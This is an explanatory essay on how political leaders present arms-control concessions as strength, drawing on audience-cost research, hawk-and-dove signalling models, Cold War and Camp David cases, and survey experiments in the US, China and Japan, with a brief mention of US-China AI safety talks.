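# How leaders present restraint as strength, in arms control and in AI

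## What a concession costs a leader at home, and how leaders describe it

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced in his *American University Commencement* address (1963) that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and presented the step as part of "a strategy of peace". In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a very different reason for talking to China about artificial intelligence (AI) safety. He said in an interview for CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries could hold such talks "because we are in the lead".

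A leader who limits a weapon or technology that a rival also wants may make the country safer but still look weak. Leaders respond partly by describing the limit as a sign of confidence, a good bargain, or a way of winning. Scholars have studied how leaders manage such reversals since Richard Nixon, a president with a long record of hostility to communism, went to China in 1972 (Goldfien 2025, *To Agree or Not to Agree*). It is harder than it looks to establish whether the words themselves help, because a leader can also escape blame by buying off critics, keeping the deal quiet, or giving up nothing that matters.

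### Concessions and their cost

A concession is something of value to a rival that a leader gives up or agrees not to do, alone or in a bargain. Restraint is a choice not to build, test or deploy something that the country could. Much restraint is also concession, but not all of it is, and some concessions involve no restraint. If a president cancels a missile that the generals already considered useless, the country has shown restraint but the rival has gained almost nothing. A president who lets the rival buy a machine it badly wants has made a concession without limiting what the country itself produces.

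Domestic cost is what a leader loses at home by conceding: approval, votes in the legislature, the support of officials and the military, perhaps the next election. Audience cost is the part of this that comes from breaking a public threat or promise. A president who limits missile defences after swearing never to do so loses support for breaking the promise, in addition to the support any president would lose for the limit itself. The idea of audience cost goes back to *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), which modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon argued that a leader who would lose a lot at home by retreating can make threats that an adversary believes.

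A leader thinking of limiting arms probably has less to fear from breaking a threat, the focus of much of the research that follows Fearon on how publics punish leaders, than from making an offer that fails. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, found in an experiment that the public is more sympathetic to a failed hawkish policy than to a failed inducement, meaning an offer of some benefit to the other side. The public penalizes leaders for the offer whether or not they had vowed never to make it. Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, found strong evidence in the historical record from 1950 to 1990 that leaders who offer a rival cooperation and get none back are more likely to lose office than leaders who take a harder line. (That leaves open what happens when the rival does return the offer, which is the usual hope in arms control.) *Audience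 Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), a statistical study, finds that having a rival shrinks audience costs in the strict sense, the penalties for broken threats. Democracies with rivals have audience costs about the size of those in autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, such as China.

Even the loss of approval that follows a broken threat has more than one cause. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the punishment for inconsistency from a "belligerence cost", which audiences impose on a leader for having threatened force in the first place. Some citizens dislike the threat more than the retreat, so a leader who steps back from confrontation may find that part of the public wanted the retreat.

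Hawks and doves differ in how much support they stand to lose at home by making a concession. Goldfien, in line with earlier work, defines hawks as leaders who favour coercive or confrontational strategies and doves as those who favour cooperation and compromise. A leader's reputation affects support at home at least as much as the leader's convictions do. When a dove proposes a deal, voters cannot easily tell whether the deal is sound or whether the dove would have proposed it anyway. This is the basis for the claim that hawks have an advantage, losing less support at home than doves when they make peace with a rival. A reputation may also have little to do with a leader's record. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the example of Harry Truman at a launch event for her book, transcribed in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024). Truman is the only president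 to have used an atomic bomb in war, yet a few years later his opponents were attacking him for having "lost" China to the communists. Saunders takes this as the best evidence that the stereotype of the "wimpy dove" hits every Democratic president. Colaresi's study uses "dove" for anyone who makes an unreturned offer, so its finding is about what leaders did, not their reputations.

### Who can make a leader pay

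The voters who would judge a leader's concession are often not paying attention. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the US Senate voted on New START, a treaty with Russia limiting nuclear arms. A majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only "a little" about it and 31 percent nothing at all. Saunders argues that voters reasonably leave foreign policy to specialists and rely on them to warn the public if something goes badly wrong.

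When voters do react, the reason is not always clear. At the same Brookings event, the journalist Edward Luce recalled that more Americans approved than disapproved of President Joe Biden until the withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, and that more had disapproved ever since. Luce asked whether the public had punished weakness or the incompetence of the exit. There is some reason to suspect incompetence. A researcher who had studied the question with Nicholas Sambanis argued in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) that domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation for keeping its word, and that earlier work had overestimated audience costs. If so, a concession that looks well managed may hurt a leader less than the same concession handled badly, whatever the leader calls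 it.

Legislators have more direct power. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and even an agreement that skips ratification may need majorities in Congress to put its terms into law. Some members object on principle, and others because they want the president to lose. Kreps and colleagues include both motives in their model of ratification and note that an observer may be unable to tell the two apart. The president also loses legislative time because, as Saunders pointed out, anything Congress takes up at the president's request displaces something else it could have passed.

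The military can hurt a treaty's chances without having a vote, because senators look to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, for a signal that the treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues regard the chiefs' backing as necessary for ratification, though not always enough, and add that a president can often appoint like-minded officers to these posts.

A leader's own officials can also resist a concession. Karlin and Burrows, in the roundtable *Elizabeth Saunders' "The Insiders' Game"*, retell two cases from Saunders's book. After the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Ronald Reagan's orders to widen the rules for using force. In 2009 Barack Obama reshaped the findings of a review of Afghanistan policy to secure the military's support, and sent 30,000 more troops, a bigger surge than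 he favoured. Both decisions were about war, and in Lebanon the officials who resisted were the cautious ones. But the same officials also take part when a president considers a limit on arms, and they can obstruct it by the same means.

In countries without contested elections, leaders have little need to persuade the public. Goldfien argues that some autocrats still answer to a circle of senior figures, who tend to know foreign affairs well and may be the leader's source of information. A Soviet or Chinese leader who concedes therefore has to convince fewer people, but a speech is less likely to sway them.

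Saunders draws a related contrast within democracies, between voters and insiders. With voters, she said, all a leader can do is "make speeches and try and persuade". Insiders are identifiable people in official posts, so a president can call them in and make offers or threats. One would therefore expect rhetoric to sway mainly the public, and legislators, generals and cabinet members to want something more concrete.

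### The frames

A frame is the description under which a leader presents a decision. Five recur in the defence of restraint, here each with an invented example:

- Confidence: "We are strong enough to stop."
- Self-interest: "This treaty helps us more than it helps them."
- Peace or national identity: "We are a people who would rather end this race than win it."
- Competition: "Sensible limits will help us win."
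- Compensation: "We will stop building here, and we will build there instead."

Appeals to self-interest and appeals to competition are similar. A leader who appeals to self-interest argues that the terms of the deal leave the country better off, while one who appeals to competition argues that the race goes on and the limit helps the country compete. Speeches seldom use only one frame. When Kennedy appealed to peace, he also expressed confidence, saying that "we do not need to use threats to prove that we are resolute".

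Critics can answer each frame differently. If a leader says an agreement serves the country's own interests, they can ask why the rival signed it. A leader who appeals to peace is asking people to care about something besides relative advantage, and hawkish critics deny that the country can safely do so. A leader can appeal to confidence only if the country can plausibly claim to be strong, and the appeal may stop working if that strength fades. Bessent made a similar point about AI in the same interview, which Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, when he doubted that there would be any talks with China if China were ahead.

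Compensation differs from the other descriptions because it can also be something the leader gives. A leader who says "we will build there instead" may be offering only comfort, or an actual shipyard. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for actual compensation, meaning extra defence effort, outside the treaty's limits, that a president grants to win legislators' votes. Obama won ratification of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Where a leader has granted that much, it would be a mistake to credit the result to the speeches alone.

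### Four questions and four outcomes

Four questions separate the cases in which a frame may have worked from those in which something else did.

1. What did the leader give up? The comparison is with what the country would otherwise have done. A promise not to build a weapon that nobody had planned to build is worth little to the rival.
2. Who could see it? Visibility comes in degrees. The text of New START was there for any citizen to read, and most Americans had heard little or nothing of it, while any senator who cared to could study every clause.
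3. What did the leader pay critics in return? Payment may take the form of a weapons programme, a post for a sceptic, or a promise about the next negotiation.
4. Did opposition fall compared with what was likely otherwise? A treaty that a quarter of the public opposes is a triumph if half would have opposed it under another description, and no achievement at all if the figure was always going to be a quarter.

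The answers yield four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the leader gave up | Who could see it | What critics received | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost fell although the concession was visible | Something of value | The public | Little or nothing | Lower than was likely otherwise |
| The leader paid the cost in another form | Something of value | The public, or at least legislators | A programme, a post or a promise | Lower, because critics gained something |
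| The leader hid the concession | Something of value | A few insiders | Often nothing | Low, because few people knew |
| The leader conceded nothing much | Little or nothing | Anyone who looked | Little or nothing | Low, because there was little to oppose |

A case can fit more than one row. A president may persuade the public with a speech and win six senators' votes by backing a bomber. A concession can also simply fail, when everyone sees it, nobody receives anything for it, and the leader is hurt politically. Saunders calls one version of this the "doves' choice", in which a dove makes the dovish decision and accepts the political damage. This kind of failure is easy to recognise because the opposition is loud.

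The four outcomes in the table are hard to tell apart because all of them can involve little public opposition. Suppose four presidents each announce a limit on missiles, and each finds a quarter of the public opposed. The first persuaded the public, the second promised the loudest critics a new submarine, the third left the painful clause in a secret letter, and the fourth gave up a missile that the air force had been trying to get rid of for years. The polls are identical, but only the first president has shown that framing works. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for low opposition. US presidents often conduct foreign policy out of the public spotlight, and *Going Private* (Baum 2004) argues that they tend to prefer this in crises where the strategic stakes are fairly modest.

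Low opposition also misleads because leaders avoid concessions that they expect to be costly. *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) makes a similar argument about threats. Researchers can observe the cost of backing down only when a leader backs down, and leaders who expect a heavy cost avoid doing so. Using a formal model and computer simulations, Schultz showed that the recorded costs therefore understate the average cost that leaders face. Suppose ten presidents consider a treaty, and signing it would cost five of them 2 points of approval and the other five 20 points. If the second group expects this and refuses to sign, the historical record will show five treaties and an average loss of 2 points, although the average across all ten presidents would be 11. Someone who read the speeches that accompanied those five treaties might well conclude that the speeches had kept the loss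 small.

Leaders do seem to choose their timing this way. Goldfien cites research finding that dovish leaders may pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls, because they anticipate the risk. Statistical methods can partly correct for this. In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Kurizaki and Whang (2015) used a model of how leaders choose in a crisis to estimate both the costs leaders incurred and those they avoided, and found larger costs in democracies than elsewhere. But these estimates depend on the model's assumptions about what leaders expected, and they concern threats.

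So the fourth question, about what would probably have happened otherwise, matters most and is the hardest to answer. A survey experiment answers it cleanly by randomly giving people different versions of the same decision, but the leader is imaginary and nobody has to live with the treaty. Historians have to use less precise methods, such as comparing similar treaties under presidents with different reputations, or looking for what a president's advisers privately expected to lose before anyone wrote the speech.

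## Theory: when a leader's words should change minds

A president who signs an arms treaty has usually seen intelligence that voters will never see, so voters have to judge the treaty partly by who proposes it. Theories of the hawk's advantage are attempts to work out what voters should conclude from that.

### Why it matters who proposes the deal

Cukierman and Tommasi gave the problem its usual form in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1995; final version 1998). They assume that voters do not fully know how policies turn into outcomes. Leaders know more because they have "access to the advice of specialists" (quoted in Goldfien) and sometimes hold classified information. Voters can therefore learn something about the state of the world from what a leader proposes. If a leader who is known to dislike compromise proposes one, conditions must favour it strongly enough to outweigh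 the dislike, whereas a dove might propose it even in less favourable conditions.

The main result of a later version, Cukierman and Tommasi (1997), is that leaders are more likely to reverse policy in extreme and unlikely circumstances, so reversals are rare. The argument works only if they are rare because, as Kreps and colleagues point out, the labels "hawk" and "dove" would stop meaning anything if leaders regularly acted against them.

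Kenneth Schultz added an electoral motive in 2005. By Goldfien's account, Schultz noted that a hawkish party's leader who pursues diplomacy moves toward the political centre, and so may please the median voter, whose vote decides a close election. This gives hawks an extra incentive to make peace, but it also weakens the original argument. Voters who know that peacemaking wins a hawk votes have less reason to think that only a good deal could have changed the hawk's mind.

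### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a rough idea of how large these effects could be. A person who sees new evidence multiplies their odds that a claim is true by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose voters at first think an arms deal is as likely to be good for the country as bad, a probability of 0.5. They believe a hawk would propose it with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. When a hawk proposes it, the odds that it is good rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. They believe a dove would propose a good deal with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.7. After a dove's proposal, the odds are only about 1.36:1, a probability of 0.58. Voters learn little from the dove's proposal because the dove would probably have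 made it either way.

Now a hawkish senator who has studied the classified details endorses the dove's deal. Voters think this senator is four times as likely to endorse a good deal as a bad one, so their odds that the deal is good quadruple. A phrase that any leader would use for a good or a bad deal, such as "this treaty makes us stronger", leaves those odds unchanged.

| What voters see | Probability that the deal is good |
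|---|---|
| A hawk proposes it | 0.89 |
| A hawk proposes it and the senator endorses it | 0.97 |
| A dove proposes it | 0.58 |
| A dove proposes it with a phrase any leader would use | 0.58 |
| A dove proposes it and the senator endorses it | 0.84 |
| A dove proposes it and the senator refuses to endorse it | 0.25 |
| A dove with a record of turning down bad deals proposes it | 0.76 |

The senator's endorsement raises belief in the dove's deal by 27 percentage points and in the hawk's by only 8. Seeking it is risky, because a dove who asks and is refused ends up much worse off than one who never asked. The figure of 0.25 assumes that the senator endorses 80 percent of good deals and 20 percent of bad ones. The last row assumes that voters have watched this dove walk away from bad deals, so they now put the chance that the dove would propose one at 0.3 instead of 0.7. That record helps the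 dove more than any phrase in a speech could. Schultz's electoral motive, by contrast, hurts the hawk. If the prospect of votes raises a hawk's chance of proposing a bad deal from 0.1 to 0.3, belief in the hawk's deal drops from 0.89 to 0.73.

The example shows that the dove's trouble comes almost entirely from the 0.7, though its inputs are invented and nobody supposes that voters do the arithmetic.

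### What the senator charges

Kreps and colleagues put the senator into a formal model. Each politician in it weighs consumption at home against a share of some international prize, which depends on how much each country spends on its military:

utility = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and γ (gamma) is how much the politician values the prize. Hawks have a high γ.

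Some made-up numbers show why doves have a credibility problem. Suppose the country spends 40 percent of its resources on the military and the rival spends 20 percent. A hawk with a γ of 1.8 would choose to spend 40 percent, while a dove with a γ of 1.25 would prefer 30 percent even without a treaty. If a treaty halved the rival's spending, the hawk would want to cut to about 32 percent and the dove to about 25. If the rival cheated and kept spending 20 percent, the hawk would rather have no treaty than cut to 32 percent alone, but the dove would still rather cut to 25 percent alone than stay at 40. The legislature therefore knows that the dove would sign the treaty whether or not the rival was going to cheat.

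In the model, the president and a defence specialist in the legislature know whether the rival will comply, but the legislator with the deciding vote does not. The president proposes a treaty, the specialist endorses it or stays silent, and the deciding legislator votes. The most hawkish presidents sign nothing, because they oppose even the smallest cut the rival would accept. Presidents from the moderately hawkish to the moderately dovish win ratification without the specialist's endorsement, since none of them would have signed the same treaty if the rival were not going to comply. The model therefore gives hawks no special power to make peace, though it does put strong doves at a disadvantage.

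A strong dove needs the specialist's endorsement, and legislators who specialise in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. If the specialist stays silent, the deciding legislator must sometimes reject the dove's treaty even though it may be good, because a legislature that always ratified treaties would encourage the dove to propose bad ones too. The dove can propose shallow cuts that the specialist will endorse without a concession, propose deeper cuts and risk losing the vote, or win the specialist's endorsement with a concession, called a ratification premium.

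A bought endorsement can still persuade, because the specialist demands a larger payment to endorse a bad treaty than a good one. In the appendix to their article, Kreps and colleagues derive the lowest payment the specialist will accept. It covers what the specialist loses by accepting the treaty over the status quo, plus whatever the specialist's party would have gained by denying the president a victory. The loss is larger if the rival is going to cheat. Suppose the lowest payment is 10 for a good treaty and 25 for a bad one. A legislator who sees the specialist endorse for 10 can conclude that the treaty is good, while one who sees a payment of 30 should worry that it is bad.

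A senator's endorsement persuades other legislators only if they can see what the president conceded to win it. If the concession is secret, they can't tell how large it was. The kind of concession also matters, because a senator who backed a treaty in return for a favour unrelated to defence would find it hard to argue that the treaty was safe. Kreps and colleagues therefore expect presidents to offer more defence effort.

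The appendix also shows that, when payments are allowed, the president proposes the cuts that a politician midway in hawkishness between the president and the specialist would have chosen. More dovish presidents get deeper cuts and make larger payments. In the model, partisan hostility has the same effect as extra hawkishness, so polarisation increases the payments. It also gives Democratic presidents in particular a reason to avoid the Senate by using executive agreements.

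The US record since 1945 loosely fits the claim that doves have to concede more than hawks to get arms treaties ratified, rather than fail more often. Republican presidents have signed more arms treaties with Moscow and won larger majorities for them, though Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between the parties in the rate of ratification. With only fifteen treaties, they could have missed a fairly large difference. They sum up their view by saying that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone to China too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

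### What a frame can add

If voters reason in roughly this way, many of the usual frames should have no effect on beliefs, because a strong president and a weak one can both say "we are strong enough to stop". A sentence changes beliefs only if leaders would hesitate to say it about a bad deal, usually because someone could show that it was false. Examples are "they will scrap 400 missiles and we will scrap 100" and "inspectors can visit any site at a day's notice". If leaders make such claims twice as often about good deals as about bad ones, voters' belief that the dove's deal is good rises from 0.58 to 0.73. An appeal to self-interest should therefore work best when it comes with terms that other people can check.

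A frame might also change what people value, which would be a change in γ in the formula, without changing their beliefs about the deal. Someone who comes to think that ending an arms race matters more than leading it will accept deeper cuts, even while trusting the rival no more than before. Leaders who appeal to peace and national identity are trying to change values in this way. The model can't show whether they succeed, because it treats each politician's γ as fixed.

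Some phrases may be more useful to the endorser than to the public. A hawkish senator inclined to support a treaty must still defend the vote to hawkish constituents, and "sensible limits will help us win" is easier to defend than an appeal to peace. If the phrase makes it easier for the senator to agree, the president can concede less to win the vote, and this could happen even if few voters ever hear the speech. But if a phrase made a bad deal as easy to endorse as a good one, the endorsement would no longer help anyone else judge the deal.

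Researchers who study framing would object that emphasis alone can shift opinion, without new facts or any lasting change in values. Most people have several half-formed thoughts about a treaty: the rival may cheat, missiles are expensive, a nuclear war would be terrible. A speech that dwells on one of these thoughts can make it count for more when they answer a pollster.

I expect this to hold best for people who know little about the treaty, as most voters do. It seems much less likely to hold for a senator whose staff have read the text. Opponents can use emphasis too, and they will talk about cheating, so an effect that appears when people hear one description may shrink when they hear two. Survey experiments can help decide between the accounts. If a phrase that carries no information still changes people's opinions, voters are doing something besides drawing inferences about the deal.

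### Leaders who do not face voters

The argument so far assumes that the public can punish the leader, and Goldfien makes the hawk's advantage depend on this. Doves are more motivated to make peace, but hawks are better able to persuade the public to accept it. Hawks therefore do better where leaders face contested elections and need the public to believe them. Without such elections, a dove can simply go ahead. Goldfien argues that the well-informed senior figures around some autocrats do not restore the hawk's advantage, because they do not need to infer anything from the leader's reputation.

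Foreign governments should prefer to negotiate with hawks in democracies, because they can get a deal accepted, and with doves in autocracies, because they want one. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists".

Goldfien tests the argument on two pairs of leaders, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Each pair consisted of an elected hawk and an unelected dove, and each ended a rivalry. The cases differ in most other respects. For instance, Egypt and Israel were neighbours fighting over land, unlike the superpowers, and Gorbachev answered to other senior Communists, while Sadat ruled personally.

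The evidence from Israel roughly matches the reasoning in Cukierman and Tommasi. Begin had led an underground paramilitary group and was known as a hardliner, yet he agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula. According to a study by Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov that Goldfien cites, Israelis generally reasoned that if even Begin had accepted this, there was no other choice. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75 percent of the public supported them. In Egypt, Sadat carried on when several foreign ministers resigned, and security men broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem.

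Americans' approval of Jimmy Carter's policy toward the Soviet Union fell as he sought cooperation, while their approval of Ronald Reagan's rose sharply when he did the same. Gorbachev had no voters to worry about and replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with an ally. After Reagan died, Gorbachev wrote that the president's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

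These cases support the mechanism better than the general rule. Goldfien chose two successes with the same pairing of leaders, so there is no elected dove or unelected hawk to compare them with, and the article relies partly on what participants and historians thought another leader could have done. The polling comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Carter was dealing with the Soviet leadership that invaded Afghanistan, while Reagan was dealing with Gorbachev. In late 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably, and some of Reagan's support must have come from that.

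Both doves also faced a backlash at home. Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in October 1981, partly over the peace with Israel, and hardliners in Gorbachev's own government tried to overthrow him in August 1991. An autocrat may not need the public's trust, but a concession that armed or powerful people hate can still endanger his rule or his life.

### The rival hears the speech too

A leader who makes a concession look painless at home may make it less convincing abroad. Rivals discount promises, since a government that means to cheat will promise as much as an honest one. They have more reason to believe an act that hurts the government taking it, because a cheat would tend to avoid it. Scholars call this costly signalling, and trouble at home is one way an act can hurt.

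Framing that makes a troop cut acceptable to voters can also make it a weaker signal to a rival. Suppose the rival thinks a leader is as likely to be sincere as not. If the cut is sure to cause an uproar at home, a sincere leader might make it with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, so the cut raises the rival's belief that the leader is sincere from 0.5 to 0.86. If framing removes the uproar, those probabilities might rise to 0.9 and 0.6, and the same cut would raise the rival's belief only to 0.6.

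*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a doctoral dissertation at Boston College, offers some evidence that officials think this way. Bowen used archives to study how US policymakers read nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War, and found that the policymakers cared about who stood to lose. When they thought a gesture would hurt the Soviet state or population but leave the leaders safe, they often dismissed it, even if it was large. They were more likely to believe leaders who had risked their own positions by angering the military, the security services or party hardliners.

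The clearest example is from December 1988, when Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The chief of the general staff and much of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, opposed such cuts. Gorbachev had won their consent to the outline by leaving out the numbers. Reagan, President-elect George H. W. Bush and Bush's adviser Brent Scowcroft all accepted that the gesture was genuine.

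Bowen's other cases are more open to argument. The Soviet leadership accepted human rights provisions in the Helsinki Accords of 1975 although the KGB, the Soviet security service, objected, and Bowen credits this with convincing Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that Moscow was sincere. But the KGB memorandum that Bowen quotes dates from December 1975, months after the signing, and Kissinger could not have seen it. In April 1956 Nikita Khrushchev raised the idea of cutting a million men with Harold Stassen, a US envoy. When Stassen doubted that the Soviet military would agree, Khrushchev replied that the government "would handle its generals". Bowen takes the reply as a sign that Khrushchev was willing to risk opposition. An American could just as well have heard a leader boasting that the cut would cost him nothing, and US officials did not believe that year's reduction was a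 sincere gesture. (For the Eisenhower years in general, Bowen puts much of the disbelief down to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who thought that weakness had forced the Soviets to make such offers.)

Even if Bowen is right, a leader should not necessarily want to be unpopular. Bush and Scowcroft thought Gorbachev was sincere but feared that hardliners would remove him and reverse the cuts, so they held back. A rival wants a sign that the leader has taken a risk, but also wants the leader to stay in office long enough to follow through. The opposition that impressed US officials came from generals and party insiders, whom a speech is least likely to win over. A president might therefore use a speech to win public support and still face enough opposition among the generals for the rival to notice.

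Compensation should be more damaging than rhetoric, because it quiets the people whose anger makes the concession believable and adds weapons the rival must face. But Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow apparently did not object to the defence increases that Carter and Obama offered while seeking ratification of their treaties. Perhaps Soviet and Russian officials expected any limit on one weapon to lead to spending on another.

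All nine of Bowen's cases involve officials in a democracy judging an autocracy, and the theory fails in at least one of them. In 1972 the Nixon administration almost completely discounted a Soviet effort to agree on principles of conduct, although the Soviet leaders had tried to show they were taking a political risk. These cases don't show how autocrats read an American president's troubles at home, and the evidence in Goldfien suggests that they may not find such troubles reassuring. Gorbachev and Sadat, for example, both wanted a counterpart whose public would support him.

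## Survey experiments on leaders who concede

The theory leaves open whether a phrase can win people over without giving any information about the deal. Survey experiments can test this. Researchers write versions of a short account of a crisis or a peace offer that differ in one feature, such as the president's reputation or the reason the government gives for retreating. They randomly assign a thousand or more people to read one version and rate the leader. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so a large gap between their ratings must come from the feature that changed.

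Some experiments compare a leader who concedes with one who does not, which measures how much approval the leader loses by conceding. Others compare a leader who explains a concession with one who concedes and gives no reason, which measures how much approval the explanation recovers. The second kind tests framing more directly, but on its own it can't show whether the leader would have done better by standing firm.

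### Hawks, doves and women who make peace

The best-known experiment on reputation is in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019). According to Mattes and Weeks (2018), they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a hypothetical President Richards, in office in 2027, when relations with China are very tense and the Arctic is a flash point. The researchers varied his party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. He either withdraws troops and cancels military exercises in the Arctic or leaves policy as it is. The withdrawal is closer to an arms limit than the concessions in most experiments, because the president stops a military activity instead of retreating from a threat.

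Conceding raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and disapproval of the hawk by 12. The hawk's advantage is the difference between those two increases:

(dove who concedes − dove who does not) − (hawk who concedes − hawk who does not) = 35 − 12 = 23 points

If the sample divided evenly, about 300 people read each of the four combinations, and the 23-point advantage has a margin of error of up to 11 points either way. The advantage is very probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 12 to 34 points. Hawks also lost support when they conceded, but their reputation reduced the loss by about two-thirds.

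Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted and asked for a second rating. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk's rating rose, the only increase in the experiment, but the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing. Colaresi's historical study found that leaders suffer when a rival ignores their offers. The experiment suggests that a dove suffers even when the rival accepts. But respondents gave the second rating only minutes after the first and may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. The benefits of a real agreement would also take years to show.

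The researchers tested two explanations for the advantage and found support for both. As the theory predicts, respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it. They were also more likely to see a hawk who conciliates as a moderate, which could help the hawk even if the policy is a poor one. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself, because the researchers measured respondents' beliefs with follow-up questions and did not assign those beliefs at random. A respondent might have said that President Richards's policy was in the national interest because they already liked him.

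Doves may also lose support for a reason unrelated to the deal. Friedman (2022) found in US election surveys that hawkish candidates have an advantage in winning votes (as distinct from making peace), even after accounting for how closely the candidates' positions matched each voter's own preferences. The advantage came from the impression that hawks are strong leaders and had nothing to do with whether they seemed decent or compassionate. A preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, confirmed that hawkish positions make a leader look stronger.

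If Friedman is right, a president can lose standing by signing a treaty that most voters want. That would explain why so many leaders describe restraint as strength, but it doesn't show that the description works. Friedman links an image of strength to the position a leader takes, and a president who signs a treaty and calls it strong has still taken the dovish position.

A woman leader may face the same disadvantage as a dove, even before she has said anything about foreign policy. *The Gendered Peace Premium* (Blair and Schwartz 2021) reports two preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans. The first varied the leader's gender and party, and whether the leader kept a hard line towards a distrusted adversary or tried conciliation. Women lost 11.5 to 14.5 percentage points more than men for conciliating. Respondents thought the same policy served the national interest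 less when a woman proposed it.

The second experiment also told respondents whether the leader was a hawk or a dove. An extra penalty of 9 to 14 points remained, but only among respondents from the other party. It seems that respondents had been using gender as a clue to how dovish the leader was, and that the leader's own supporters stopped once they were told. The experiment also replicated the hawk's advantage found by Mattes and Weeks, and the advantage held for leaders of either gender.

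Blair and Schwartz quote Barnett Rubin, who worked on Afghanistan for the US government, as saying that Hillary Clinton was "very reluctant to move" on peace with the Taliban. Rubin explained that anyone hoping to be the first woman president had to leave no doubt about her toughness. If other leaders reason this way, the women most exposed to the penalty will make few peace offers.

### Reasons for backing down

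Experiments on what leaders say have mostly dealt with territorial crises. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, studied five ways a Chinese leader could retreat from a confrontation with Japan. In a 2015 survey in China, they compared approval of each strategy with approval of a concession alone. Four strategies raised approval: pledging economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's "peaceful identity", citing the cost of conflict to China's development, and accepting mediation by the United Nations. The fifth, backing down in the face of US military threats, lowered approval.

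Two of the successful strategies involve action, while the appeals to peace and to development consist only of words. A leader who imposes sanctions offers the public a kind of compensation by putting another form of pressure on Japan, and a leader who accepts mediation shares the responsibility with an outside body.

The appeal to peace bears most directly on the question the theory left open. It raised approval even though any Chinese leader could make it after any retreat, so respondents must have been doing something besides judging whether the concession was a good one. Perhaps the appeal reminded them of something they already valued.

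Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that tough talk can also help a leader who does nothing. They ran two experiments in China about its territorial and maritime disputes, one with an invented scenario and one that reminded respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, or vague threats that turned out to be empty. A leader who expects to compromise therefore has some reason to talk tough in general terms but avoid specific commitments.

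Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government justified present restraint by invoking future success. This result comes closer than the others described here to testing the competition frame. Reminders of a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers also raised approval, which is more surprising because one might expect old grievances to make restraint harder to accept.

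Some of these effects may come from respondents recognising what they are supposed to say. Wariness of criticising the Chinese government would inflate approval in every group, which alone would not distort the comparison. But China's peaceful character and its past humiliation are familiar official themes, and a respondent who sees one of them in a survey may take it as a sign that approval is the correct answer.

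American respondents have less reason for such caution, and they also respond to justifications. Levendusky and Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that a US president who cited new information when abandoning a threat lost less approval than one who abandoned it without doing so. The excuse is attractive because it presents the retreat as a response to changed circumstances instead of a failure of nerve. Voters usually can't check it because the information may be secret, so a president who simply regretted the threat could give the same excuse.

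The most complete figures come from Nguyen Cao (2025), *To war or not to war*, which surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters online in December 2021. They read a scenario in which China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. In the scenario, the Japanese government took a tough position and later backed down. One group read no reason for the retreat, and the other five groups each read a different reason.

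| Reason the government gave | Approval (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | – |
| China was threatening war | 36 | +15 |
| Retaking the territory would cost many lives | 38 | +17 |
| China was threatening economic sanctions | 22 | +1 |
| Japan would take China to an international court | 42 | +21 |
| Japan would ask the United Nations to mediate | 35 | +14 |

Each group had roughly 320 people, so these changes have a margin of error of about 7 points and the order of the four successful reasons is uncertain. Going to court and calling in the United Nations are also actions, and they may have appealed to people partly because Japan seemed to be fighting back by other means. But the warnings about war and casualties involved no further action and did nearly as well.

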